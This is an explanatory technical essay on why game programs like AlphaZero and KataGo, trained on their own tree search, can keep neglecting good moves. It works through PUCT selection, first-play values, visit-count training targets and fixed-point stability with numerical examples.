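# How game programs trained on their own search can keep their blind spots

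## How does a game program learn from its own search?

AlphaZero and KataGo are programs that learn board games by playing against themselves, and both reach superhuman strength. Each combines a neural network with a tree search. The network estimates, in a single step, which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search then reads ahead, mostly along the moves the network rates highly. During training, the network learns to predict how much the search examined each move.

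This arrangement can also preserve an error. If the network rates a good move very low, the search may never examine it, and the network will then learn from a record that again shows the move as worthless. A blind spot is a good move, or a refutation of a bad one, that a trained program persistently fails to consider or misjudges. How a blind spot can persist through millions of training games depends on the details of the loop, especially how the search treats a move it has not yet tried.

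### Origins

DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned partly from records of human games. In 2017, two teams working independently trained programs on the results of the programs' own searches instead. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. When both programs used 10,000 search iterations per move, the finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer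 Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described DeepMind's version, AlphaGo Zero. The program started from random play, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

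KataGo, an open-source Go program, followed in 2019. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that its main training run took 19 days and 4.2 million games on at most 28 graphics processors. KataGo was then stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its code and trained networks are public, so outsiders can examine it in ways they could not examine DeepMind's programs.

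Volunteers have kept KataGo's training going in a public run since 28 November 2020. In the autumn of 2026 its website listed 106,306,899 training games and 958 networks, up from 93,401,720 games and 941 networks in April. In late August the project began moving its self-play from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, to transformers, in which each point can use information directly from every other point.

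### A few terms of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. In a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid the immediate recapture, which would repeat the position. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing their stones occupy or surround, the second player gets extra points as compensation, typically 7.5, and the higher total wins.

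### One playout, step by step

The network takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives every move a probability, called the policy prior and written P(a) for a move a. The value v is a number between -1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win).

The search starts at the current board position, called the root, and uses playouts to grow a tree of possible continuations. Each playout has four steps and adds one new position to the tree.

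In the first step, selection, the search starts at the root and follows moves chosen by a fixed rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The second step, expansion, adds that position. In the third, evaluation, the network evaluates the new position once and outputs priors for the moves available there and a value v. (Older programs also played the game out with quick, rough moves to see who won. AlphaGo Zero dropped this and uses only the network unless the game has ended.) In the last step, backup, the search retraces its path to the root, adds one to the visit count N(a) of every move on the way, and includes the new value in each move's running average, Q(a), which is its estimate of the move's value. The sign of v flips from one level to the next, since a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

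The rule that governs selection goes by the name PUCT. In KataGo, as Wu gives it, the search takes the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)), with c = 1.1,

where N without a move is the number of playouts so far through all the moves together. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that deserve a further look. It is proportional to the prior, it shrinks as the move collects visits of its own, and it grows slowly as visits go to the other moves.

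For example, a position might have only two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with 0.3. After 100 playouts, A might have 80 visits and a value estimate of 0.10, and B 20 visits and an estimate of 0.05. The rule then gives A a total of 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.7 × 10 / 81, or about 0.195, and B a total of 0.05 + 1.1 × 0.3 × 10 / 21, or about 0.207. The next playout goes through B, despite its lower value estimate, because the search has explored it less. As visits accumulate, both bonuses shrink relative to the difference in value, and the better move gets a growing share of the playouts. Wu notes that when the value estimates are equal, this formula spreads playouts roughly in proportion to the prior, P.

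### The value of a move nobody has tried

The formula requires a Q(a) for every move, but a move with no visits has no average. Programmers must therefore assume a number, called the first-play value, and they have chosen different ones.

In AlphaGo Zero's search, every new move starts with a value of Q = 0, halfway between a loss and a win. The 2017 AlphaZero preprint keeps that search except where it states a change, and it states no change to this value. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess, has published conflicting accounts of AlphaZero's starting value. Its *Alphazero Primer* gives 0, a draw, while *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), a post about the newly published AlphaZero paper, gives -1, a loss. The accounts may conflict because of a difference in scale, since 0 means a loss if results run from 0 to 1, but that is a guess. The preprint's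 scale runs from -1 to 1, and on that scale 0 is the better-documented value.

The first-play value affects how readily a program tries new moves. With a value of 0, when the program is comfortably ahead and its tried moves average 0.6, every untried move starts 0.6 lower, and only a large bonus can make up the gap. When the program is losing and its tried moves average -0.6, every untried move starts higher than that average, so the program soon tries many of them. With a value of -1, an untried move nearly always starts far below the tried ones.

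In KataGo, Wu instead sets the first-play value to the average value of the parent position minus 0.2 · √P(explored), where P(explored) is the sum of the priors of the moves already tried. An untried move thus starts at most 0.2 below the position's average, and the deduction grows as the search reaches moves that the network thought less likely. However, when the search adds random noise to the priors at the root, as it does in the searches that produce KataGo's policy training data, the deduction at the root is zero, so an untried move there starts at the position's average value.

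### From visits to training data

After a set number of playouts, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 playouts per move in training and AlphaZero used 800. KataGo varies the number. In its main run, a quarter of the turns got a full search of 600 playouts, later raised to 1,000, and the rest got a quick search of 100, later raised to 200. Only the turns with full searches were recorded for training. Wu introduced the split because the value output learns best from many games, even if the play is slightly careless, while the policy output learns best from fewer but deeper searches.

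The program records each search as a policy target, normally each move's share of the visits, N(a)/N. KataGo first subtracts visits that its exploration methods forced on a move if they did not show the move to be good. Every program records this target only for the root, the position where the search starts. A search of 800 playouts may reach several hundred positions, but it trains the network's policy on only one of them.

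A simpler target is the single move that the search preferred. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 positions from Hex. The networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the single-move target and 47.7% for the visit shares, yet the network trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. (A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.) Training on visit shares penalizes the network less for confusing two moves of similar strength than for confusing a good move with a bad one. Anthony and colleagues also wanted visit shares because later searches will use the network's ratings of all the moves, so the ratings need to be right even for moves that the current search never chooses.

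The value output is trained to predict the result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, from the perspective of the player to move. Every recorded position in a game shares that one result. Wu stresses that this provides only one noisy bit of information per game, so KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will end up owning each point on the board.

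Training then adjusts the network's weights θ by gradient descent so as to make a loss function small. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero it is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + λ‖θ‖²,

where π(a) is the policy target and the sum runs over all moves. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the result. The last part, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing too large. The middle part is the cross-entropy between target and policy, and it is smallest when P equals π. In the example with two moves, suppose the search ends after the 101st playout, the one that went to B. The targets are then 80/101 and 21/101, or about 0.79 and 0.21, while the priors were 0.7 and 0.3. The cross-entropy stands at 0.533 and would fall to 0.511 if the network matched the target exactly. Gradient descent raises the network's score for A in proportion to the gap between 0.79 and 0.7, lowers its score for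 B in the same way, and stops pushing once the gaps are closed.

The complete cycle is short:

network (priors and values) → search (visit counts) → targets (visit shares and game results) → new network → next search

The programs differ in when a new network replaces the old one. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far, and in KataGo's main run it had to win at least 100 of 200. AlphaZero had no such test and updated a single network continually.

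### Why imitating the search should help

A network would not improve by learning only to repeat its own opinions, so the method depends on the search playing better than the network that guides it. Silver and colleagues call the search a "powerful policy improvement operator" and place their method in the tradition of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using those estimates to play better. In their method, the search improves the play, the results of games played with search provide the estimates, and the network is trained on both.

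A search should outplay its network because it works with the exact rules and consults the network at hundreds of later positions, where the consequences of a move are clearer. The AlphaZero preprint adds that the errors in these evaluations tend to cancel when the search averages them. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when its network played alone and 5,185 with search. Anthony and colleagues showed that a better network also improves the search. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search until it played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it, and then used the network to guide the same kind of search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, while a plain search with twice as many iterations won only 56%.

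All of this describes play on average. Silver and colleagues write that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the raw network, which doesn't guarantee a stronger move in any particular position. Anthony and colleagues state that the expert's strength limits how strong the new apprentice can become in each round. The network can learn a correction only after it appears in the visit counts, and Wu notes that with too few playouts the search hardly departs from the prior and the policy does not readily improve.

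The program can learn from a move only if its search visits that move. The formula that Anthony and colleagues used in Hex included an exploration bonus that did not depend on the network's output, and it made the search try every move at the root at least once. PUCT, the formula DeepMind used, has no such term, so DeepMind added random noise to the root priors to encourage exploration. Without the noise, an unvisited move can get its first visit only through its prior and the first-play value that the programmers assigned to it.

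## How does a neglected move stay neglected?

A position with three legal moves is enough to illustrate one full round of search and training. Move A has a prior of 0.90 and a value estimate of 0.55. Move B has a prior of 0.099 and an estimate of 0.50. Move C is the best move, with a true value of 0.80, but its prior is only 0.001. The search runs for 800 playouts, as AlphaZero's did in training, with KataGo's constant c = 1.1 and no random noise on the priors. An untried move starts at the root's value, the average over all playouts so far. To simplify the arithmetic, the estimates for A and B stay constant.

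### The search

Before the first playout N is 0, so every bonus is 0 and the three moves tie. The tie goes to the move with the highest prior, which is A, and A gets the first nine playouts. B's bonus grows with √N over those playouts. After the ninth it is 1.1 × 0.099 × 3, or 0.327, while A's has shrunk to 1.1 × 0.90 × 3 / 10, or 0.297, so B gets the tenth. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, breaks the initial tie the same way. In the forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, the hobbyist xela traced that program's search playout by playout. In the first position xela traced, the second choice had a prior of 29%, against 45% for the first, and got its first playout at about playout 14.

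After 800 playouts the position at the root is as follows.

| Move | Prior | Value | Playouts | Bonus | Score | Policy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.550 | 765 | 0.037 | 0.587 | 0.956 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.500 | 35 | 0.086 | 0.586 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.548 (assumed) | 0 | 0.031 | 0.579 | 0 |

C falls less than 0.008 short of getting its first playout. Its true value of 0.80 has not affected the result, because the network has never evaluated the position after C.

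This search improves on the network by the usual measure, the average value of the moves played. A player who drew moves at random from the priors would average 0.545, and one who drew them from the policy target would average 0.548. But the target also removes the one move that could have produced a large improvement. In other cases even the average gets worse. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A search that tries only the two likeliest moves chooses a move worth 0, although drawing from the priors would have averaged 0.2. They conclude that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network if it does not visit every move at the root, though they add that it works well when playouts are plentiful.

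### How many playouts a move gets

The scores of A and B in the table are almost equal, and this is no accident. Each playout goes to the move with the highest score and lowers that move's bonus, so the search keeps levelling the scores of the moves it has tried. Writing S for the best move's score, a tried move a will end up near the point where

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) = S.

Solving for the visit count gives

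N(a) ≈ c · P(a) · √N / gap − 1, where gap = S − Q(a).

The gap is how far the move's value estimate is below the best move's score. For B it is 0.587 − 0.500, or 0.087, and the rule gives 3.08 / 0.087 − 1, about 34.6. Since playouts come in whole numbers, B gets 35. For C, whose assumed value is 0.548, the rule gives −0.2, so C gets none.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, reached an equivalent formula from another direction. They showed that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

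Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far y departs from the prior P, and λ is roughly c/√N in a long search. The search thus strikes a compromise between the value estimates and the prior, and the prior's influence fades as playouts accumulate. However, the exact solution gives every move with a positive prior some share, while a search can only hand out whole playouts. Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of visit counts. They also point out that the target improves only for moves the search has sampled at least once, and that some moves need a very large budget to be sampled even once.

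Under this rule, a neglected move gets its first playout only if its bonus, c · P(a) · √N, exceeds the gap measured from the first-play value. It gets a second only if half that bonus exceeds the gap measured from the network's evaluation of the position after the move.

### The first playout

If the search in the example continued past 800 playouts, C would get its first at playout 998. While A gets nearly all the playouts, its bonus is about c · P(A) / √N and C's is c · P(C) · √N. The two are equal when N reaches P(A)/P(C), which is 900 here. The remaining delay comes from B, whose playouts pull the root's average slightly below A's value. If C's prior were 0.0002, C would not get a playout until about playout 5,000. A prior that low is plausible, since Wu's picture of a small KataGo network's policy uses a colour scale that goes down to about 0.0002.

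Starting an untried move at the root's value favors C. If C started at 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, its bonus would need about 250,000 playouts to make up the whole 0.55. With KataGo's full deduction of 0.2, where it applies, C would get its first playout after about 35,000. Leela Chess Zero also makes a deduction that grows as the search reaches less likely moves, on the reasoning that unexplored moves are probably worse than explored ones because their priors are lower. This saves playouts when the priors are right, which is most of the time, but when a prior is wrong, the search takes longer to reveal it.

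A search can also widen because the favoured moves turn out worse than expected. Leela Zero gives untried moves a starting value equal to the network's evaluation of the parent position, minus a deduction, so this value does not fall when the tried moves do. In one position that xela traced, the two leading replies had dropped below the starting value by playout 22, and the search tried a new move, then another at playout 27, and so on. A neglected move is therefore most likely to stay neglected when the familiar alternatives are reasonably good, as A is here.

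More playouts per search would let the program reach C, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on a small budget, notes that very deep searches can take too much compute to run in sufficient numbers.

### The second playout

What happens after playout 998 depends on how the network evaluates the position it has just reached.

Suppose first that the network correctly values it at 0.80. C's score jumps to about 0.82, against 0.58 for A and B, and C gets every playout until about the 13,400th, when B's bonus has grown enough for the search to try B again. By playout 2,000, C has 1,003 playouts, A has 956 and B has 41. Even a search that stopped at 1,000 playouts would help, because it would give C 3 playouts and a target of 0.003, three times its prior. If the network learned that target exactly, the next search would reach C at about playout 330 and give it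 all the remaining playouts, so the error would be almost gone after two rounds. A search of 800 playouts would have ended before reaching C, leaving it with a target of zero.

Now suppose the network misjudges the position after C and returns 0.40. C's score drops to about 0.42. By the rule, the second playout has to wait until

1.1 × 0.001 × √N / 2

exceeds a gap of about 0.154, which happens at roughly 78,000 playouts, or nearly a hundred times the budget of a training search. The threshold grows with the square of the gap and with the inverse square of the prior, so halving the prior roughly quadruples the wait. A mild misjudgement matters much less. Had the network returned 0.54, only a little below A, the second playout would have come at about 2,800.

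Wu saw this second obstacle in informal tests of KataGo. Even when random noise had led the search to a good move, a poor first evaluation could stop the search from returning to it, so the move remained undiscovered. He therefore made the search give a minimum number of playouts to moves it had tried. KataGo also drops a move from the policy target if pruning leaves it with a single playout. If C received one unfavourable playout in a search of 1,000, the target would thus be the same as if the search had never tried C. AlphaZero uses each move's unpruned share of visits as the target, so it would record 0.001 for C. This happens to equal C's prior, so the prior would stay the same.

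### What training does with a zero

It might seem that an unvisited move simply supplies no training signal, and that its prior would stay at 0.001 until something else changed it. In fact the signal is negative. The network's policy output is a raw score z(a) for every move, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b).

Substituting this into the cross-entropy loss, and using the fact that the target π sums to 1, gives

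−Σ π(b) log P(b) = −Σ π(b) z(b) + log Σ e^z(b).

The first term's derivative with respect to z(a) is −π(a), and the second term's is P(a). The gradient on a move's logit is therefore P(a) − π(a), the predicted probability minus the target, and gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction.

In the example, the gradient is 0.900 − 0.956 = −0.056 for A, 0.099 − 0.044 = 0.055 for B and 0.001 − 0 = 0.001 for C, so training raises the probability of A and lowers those of B and C. B stops falling at 0.044. The gradient for C is only about one fifty-fifth of B's, but it keeps lowering C for as long as C has any probability left. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of chess networks that play without search, describes the loss as one that penalises dropping any move the search visited. If B's probability fell towards zero, the term −0.044 · log P(B) would grow without limit. The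 corresponding term for C is multiplied by zero, so it adds nothing to the loss however small P(C) becomes.

Since the push on C is proportional to C's own probability, it weakens as it succeeds. Treating training time t as continuous, and letting a constant k stand for the learning rate and the small effect of the other logits,

d log P(C) / dt ≈ −k · P(C), so P(C) ≈ P₀ / (1 + k · P₀ · t),

where P₀ is the prior at the start. In the long run the probability falls roughly as 1/t. If it takes a certain amount of training to get from 0.001 to 0.0005, it takes twice as much to reach 0.00025 and four times as much to get from there to 0.000125. The probability never reaches zero, but the next search starts from a worse position than the last one. Once C's prior has halved, and A and B have settled at their new targets, the first playout moves from 998 to about 2,000.

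This derivation assumes that training can freely set C's logit for one position. A real network computes the logits for all positions from the same weights, so training on other positions can raise C's prior if C resembles moves that are good there, or lower it faster if C resembles bad ones. Whether the decline settles into a stable fixed point therefore depends partly on the other positions in training.

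Using visit shares as the target penalizes unvisited moves, but other targets avoid this. Danihelka and colleagues build theirs from value estimates. They use the value that the search found for a visited move and the current policy's average value for an unvisited one, which assumes that the unvisited move is neither better nor worse than usual. C would therefore not automatically get a zero, but it would still lose ground to A, whose estimate is above that average.

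Training on visit shares can also reinforce a bad move because the search tried it. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) tests this in Tightrope, a small environment with a chain of 11 states and 100 possible actions in each. Most of the actions end the episode. With few playouts per decision, a program trained on visit counts in the manner of AlphaZero struggled to retain which actions were safe, especially when the only reward came at the end of the chain. A program that learned the value estimates did much better. With larger search budgets, both programs solved the task reliably. Hamrick and colleagues designed Tightrope to be hard for visit counts, and one of their tests allowed only 10 playouts for 100 actions, whereas AlphaZero had about two playouts for every legal move on an empty Go board. The result supports the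 mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters in Go.

### Low prior and wrong evaluation

A low prior and a wrong first evaluation can occur separately, and they obstruct C at different points. A low prior can keep a move out of the search only until its first playout. If the evaluation is right, that one playout is enough to start the correction.

A move can stay neglected solely because its prior is low, as a feature of KataGo 1.9.0 illustrates. The program lets users attach a penalty to chosen moves, and one user tried a bonus instead, hoping to make KataGo analyse joseki moves that it tended to overlook. The bonus seemed to have no effect. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained why in June 2021 in the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*. He imagined an absurdly large bonus for playing on the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board and normally a terrible first move. The search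 cannot detect the bonus until that move gets at least one playout, after which it would find the move. The bonus guarantees a favourable evaluation, so the low prior is the only obstacle in this example.

Trained networks also underrate moves whose consequences they evaluate correctly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of a Leela Chess Zero network favours the winning move but the final policy output prefers another. In 97.0% of the 8,648 such positions they collected, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the policy's preferred move. They also report that the policy's own training target would put almost all its weight on the winning move. A search would therefore correct these errors, so the loop described here can't explain why they persist.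 Sandmann and colleagues attribute them instead to a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sound but fails on sacrifices. Their selection favours this result, because they kept only puzzles in which the network gave more than 50% to each of the player's later winning moves. Even so, a low prior on a good move is not enough to show that an error is self-sustaining.

A wrong evaluation can sustain a different error, in which the search tries the move and rejects it. Suppose C starts with a reasonable prior of 0.10, taken from A, but the network and every playout after C keep returning 0.40. The search gives C 16 of its 800 playouts, so its target is 0.02. If the network matches its targets exactly, the next two searches give C 3 playouts and then 1. A persistent misjudgement can therefore turn a reasonable prior into a low one. Unlike a low prior, though, the misjudgement is open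 to correction along the way, because each playout through C examines another position, where a better evaluation can change the average.

A program can keep misjudging a move even in a very long search. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver had found the winning moves. In one puzzle the only winning move is at K1. A losing move at F11 started with a low prior but had received almost all the visits by the time the search reached 25,600. The search could therefore promote a low-prior move that it evaluated favourably. K1 gained visits for a while and then lost them again, and KataGo still did not evaluate it as a win in searches of more than 200,000 visits. These are composed puzzles decided by half a point, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary games.

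The policy and the value can also disagree in the opposite way to how they do in Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) presents an AlphaZero example in which the policy picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss. The two outputs are trained on different targets, so one can be right while the other is wrong.

C is much harder to recover when it has both a low prior and a wrong evaluation. The search rarely tries it, and when it does, the move looks bad. The two faults are often connected, because neglecting a good follow-up can be enough to make a move look bad. In the same forum thread, Spight suggested a position from an 1861 game in which Leela Zero passes over a good move at G3. The move's prior was about 7%, so it was hardly neglected at the outset. In xela's trace, the search first tried G3 at playout 93 and rated it about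 level with the favourite at B5. After a few more playouts G3 looked worse, and it ended with 43 of the 10,000 playouts. When xela played G3 and ran the search from there, Leela Zero gave Black a 46% chance of winning, compared with 41% after B5.

Part of the explanation was that the search from the original position never tried a strong continuation for Black six moves later, which had a prior of about 1%. When the same search program used ELF OpenGo's network instead of Leela Zero's, it gave that continuation 994 playouts and looked only at G3 from playout 4,319 onwards. xela cautioned that this might not be the full explanation. Wu similarly observed that the move KataGo fails to find is sometimes not the real blind spot, or not the only one, and that the problem may be a move deeper in the sequence.

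## Is such a blind spot a stable fixed point?

One round of search and training turns a policy prior into a new one. If training copied the policy target exactly and the value estimates never changed, the new prior would depend only on the old one, and the loop would apply the same map repeatedly. A prior that this map returns unchanged is a fixed point. It is stable if a slightly different prior drifts back to it over the following rounds, and unstable if the difference grows. The small accidental changes that training always produces would be enough to end a blind spot at an unstable fixed point, but not one at a stable fixed point.

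### The map with an ideal search

If we ignore for now that playouts come in whole numbers, the visit shares y follow the compromise that Grill and colleagues describe in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They maximise Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ is about c/√N. For N = 800 playouts and c = 1.1, λ is about 0.039.

The derivative of this expression with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ P(a)/y(a). Since the shares must sum to 1, the maximum lies where the derivative has the same value α for every move. Solving for the share gives

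π(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)).

Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* that the derivative is the PUCT score, apart from the 1 in its denominator. The ideal policy is therefore the one that makes all the scores equal.

The constant α has a simple meaning too. Multiplying both sides by α − Q(a) and summing over the moves gives α − Σ π(a) Q(a) = λ. So α is λ plus V, the average value under the new policy, which in a search is the average value at the root. The change in a move's prior over one round is therefore

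π(a) / P(a) = λ / (λ + V − Q(a)).

A move gains probability if its value estimate is above the new average and loses probability if it is below. The speed of the change depends on how large the difference is relative to λ. The following factors apply once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one move, so that V no longer changes much.

| Estimate relative to the average | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds |
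|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 below | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 below | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| 0.15 below | 0.21 | 0.0000001 |

If all moves have the same value estimate, every factor is 1 and every prior stays the same. A disturbance to such a fixed point doesn't grow or die out, so the point is neither stable nor unstable. Wu reports that informal tests of KataGo suggest this property matters for convergence. Other formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program win more matches, unless something like KataGo's pruning separated the policy target from the raw visit counts.

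Suppose instead that the search has the right value for every move. In the three-move example, C has a prior of 0.001 and a value of 0.80, against 0.55 for the favourite, A. Solving for α gives C a share of 0.85 after one round and 0.98 after two. The size of the prior hardly matters here. With a prior of one in a million, C would also reach about 0.85 in the first round, because no smaller share could level the scores when C is so much better than A. Recovery takes longer when the advantage is small. If C's value were 0.56, its prior would grow by about a third per round at first, and C would need about 24 rounds to go from 0.001 to 0.5.

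The third case is a good move that the search underrates. If the estimate for C stays at 0.40, C loses about four-fifths of its prior in every round, so a prior of 0.001 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁰ after ten rounds. Much smaller errors have the same effect if they last. If two equally good moves start with equal priors and the search keeps underrating one by 0.01, that move's prior falls below 0.00125 in about 29 rounds.

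In this model, however, C can recover even from a prior of 10⁻¹⁰. If the evaluation of C changed to 0.80 after those ten rounds, the next search would give C a share of 0.84. The policy that always plays A is a fixed point, but it is stable only while C's estimated value is below A's. Once the values are right, C will come to dominate from any nonzero prior. Only a prior of exactly zero is absorbing whatever the values are, since zero times any factor is zero, and a softmax never outputs exactly zero in exact arithmetic.

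### Whole playouts create a trap

If C starts at the root's average value, its factor in the ideal model is 1, so its ideal share of 800 playouts is 0.001 × 800, or 0.8. A real search can only assign whole playouts. It assigns none to C, so C's training target is zero.

The prior at which this happens follows from the same formulas. The best score at the end of the search is about V + λ. An untried move has a bonus of c · P(a) · √N, so if its first-play value lies an amount δ below the root's average, it gets a playout only if

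c · P(a) · √N > λ + δ, or P(a) > 1/N + δ / (c√N).

With no deduction, the edge is simply 1/N. That agrees with the worked example, in which a prior of 0.001 earned its first playout at playout 998. Other first-play values push the edge much higher:

| First-play value | Edge at 800 playouts | Edge at 1,600 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| The root's average | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 below the root's average | 0.0077 | 0.0052 |
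| 0, when the root's average is 0.55 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

Doubling the playouts halves the edge in the first row but cuts it by only about a third in the other two, where the deduction matters more than the rounding. If first-play values are 0 and the program is losing, δ is negative and there is no edge.

Two nearly equal priors can lead to very different results if only one is high enough for C to get a playout before the search ends. With 800 playouts, no deduction and a prior of 0.0013, C gets its first playout at about playout 770. If the network evaluates the new position correctly, C also gets the remaining 30 or so, which makes its target about 0.04. In the next search, C gets its first playout after roughly 25 others, and then almost all the rest. With a prior of 0.0012, C would get its first playout at about playout 830, after the search has ended. Its target is therefore zero, and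 if training copied that target exactly, C would be gone for good.

Rounding thus turns an unstable fixed point into a locally stable one. After any disturbance that leaves C's prior below the threshold, training returns to the policy that always plays A, even though C is better and the network would rate it higher if the search tried it. In practice C's prior never quite reaches zero, so C can still come back, but only if a disturbance is large enough to push its prior above the threshold.

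Priors commonly fall in this region, the basin of attraction. If a policy gives its favourite move 0.9 on an empty Go board, the other 361 options (360 points and the pass) share the remaining 0.1, an average of less than 0.0003. Nearly all of them fall inside the basin, most of them deservedly. An untrained network would give each of the 362 moves a prior of about 0.0028, above 1/800, so the first searches on an empty board could try every one. The program comes to neglect moves during training, when it lowers their priors for reasons that may have been sound in most positions or at an earlier stage of its play.

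KataGo slightly flattens the priors at the root before it searches, by raising each to the power 1/1.03 and rescaling them. Wu took the idea from SAI, another program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, to make the policy converge more stably. In the three-move example, this would raise C's prior from 0.001 to about 0.0012, still just below the threshold for 800 playouts.

The theorems that Grill and colleagues prove do not rule out the trap. To avoid dividing by zero, they add one extra visit for every move when they define visit shares, so an untried move always has a positive share in their formulas. They say this does not affect the generality of their results. That is fair for their claim that the search tracks the ideal policy, but the real training target does contain zeros. Their bound on the distance between the two policies is also loose enough to allow the trap. If the ideal policy stays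 constant during the search, no move's share differs from its probability under that policy by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of moves and N is the number of playouts. With 800 playouts, the limit is 0.0025 for 3 moves, which is more than C's prior, and 0.31 for the 362 moves on an empty Go board.

Grill and colleagues argue for replacing visit counts partly because the counts barely change when a search finds a strong move late, while the ideal policy, which they compute directly from the value estimates, changes at once. In the example, if a search of 1,000 playouts first tries C at playout 998 and gets the right value, C's visit share is 0.003 and its ideal share is 0.86. Before that playout, though, the ideal policy would also depend on the value assumed for C. Grill and colleagues initialise untried moves at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, so C's share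 would still shrink in each round, by a factor instead of all at once.

They also propose choosing moves inside the search at random, in proportion to the ideal policy, instead of always taking the highest-scoring move, as PUCT does. This replaces the sharp cutoff for visiting a move with a probability. A move whose share stayed at 0.001 would have a 55% chance of at least one visit in 800 playouts. Frankston and Howard's search distributes playouts according to the priors and rounds at random, so a move with a prior of 0.001 gets one playout in about 80% of searches with that budget. If the move gets no playout, their algorithm sets its target to exactly zero, but a network that only partially copies its targets will usually get another chance to correct this.

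### What the improvement theorem requires

A loop built on policy improvement can stop at a policy that is plainly not the best. Policy improvement is easy to confuse with greedification. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define a policy improvement operator as an update that makes the policy worse in no position and better in at least one, unless the policy is already optimal. They define greedification as an update that never lowers the average of the *estimated* move values in any position, and raises it in at least one unless the policy already picks only the moves with the highest estimates. Greedification guarantees improvement when the estimates are exact, meaning that each equals the true result of playing that move and then continuing with the current policy.

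The ideal search is a greedification. It multiplies each move's prior by a factor that rises with the move's value estimate, which shifts probability towards moves with higher estimates, so the average estimate can't fall. In the real search, this guarantee fails at the untried moves. In the example, the estimates for A and B are exact, but C is worth 0.80 and its estimate of 0.548 is only an assumption. Oren and colleagues add that a common smooth update, which multiplies the prior by an exponential function of the value, is a greedification only if the prior gives every move a positive probability.

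*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. Danihelka and colleagues disagree, stating that training on visit counts does not guarantee an improvement, especially with few playouts, even when the search correctly evaluates every move it considers.

Their example has three moves with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the last move is worth 1 and the others 0. It concerns a simpler heuristic, but AlphaZero's own rule also fails on it if there is no noise. The first playout goes to the first move, and the second goes to the second move because its 0.3 now exceeds the first move's 0.5/2. Each of these moves then has half the visits, and the average value is 0, compared with 0.2 under the prior. The third playout returns to the first move and leaves the average at 0.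 The fourth reaches the good move and raises the average to 0.25, and from then on the search keeps returning to that move. The policy is therefore worse than the prior after two or three playouts and better after four or more, even though the value estimates of the tried moves are perfect throughout.

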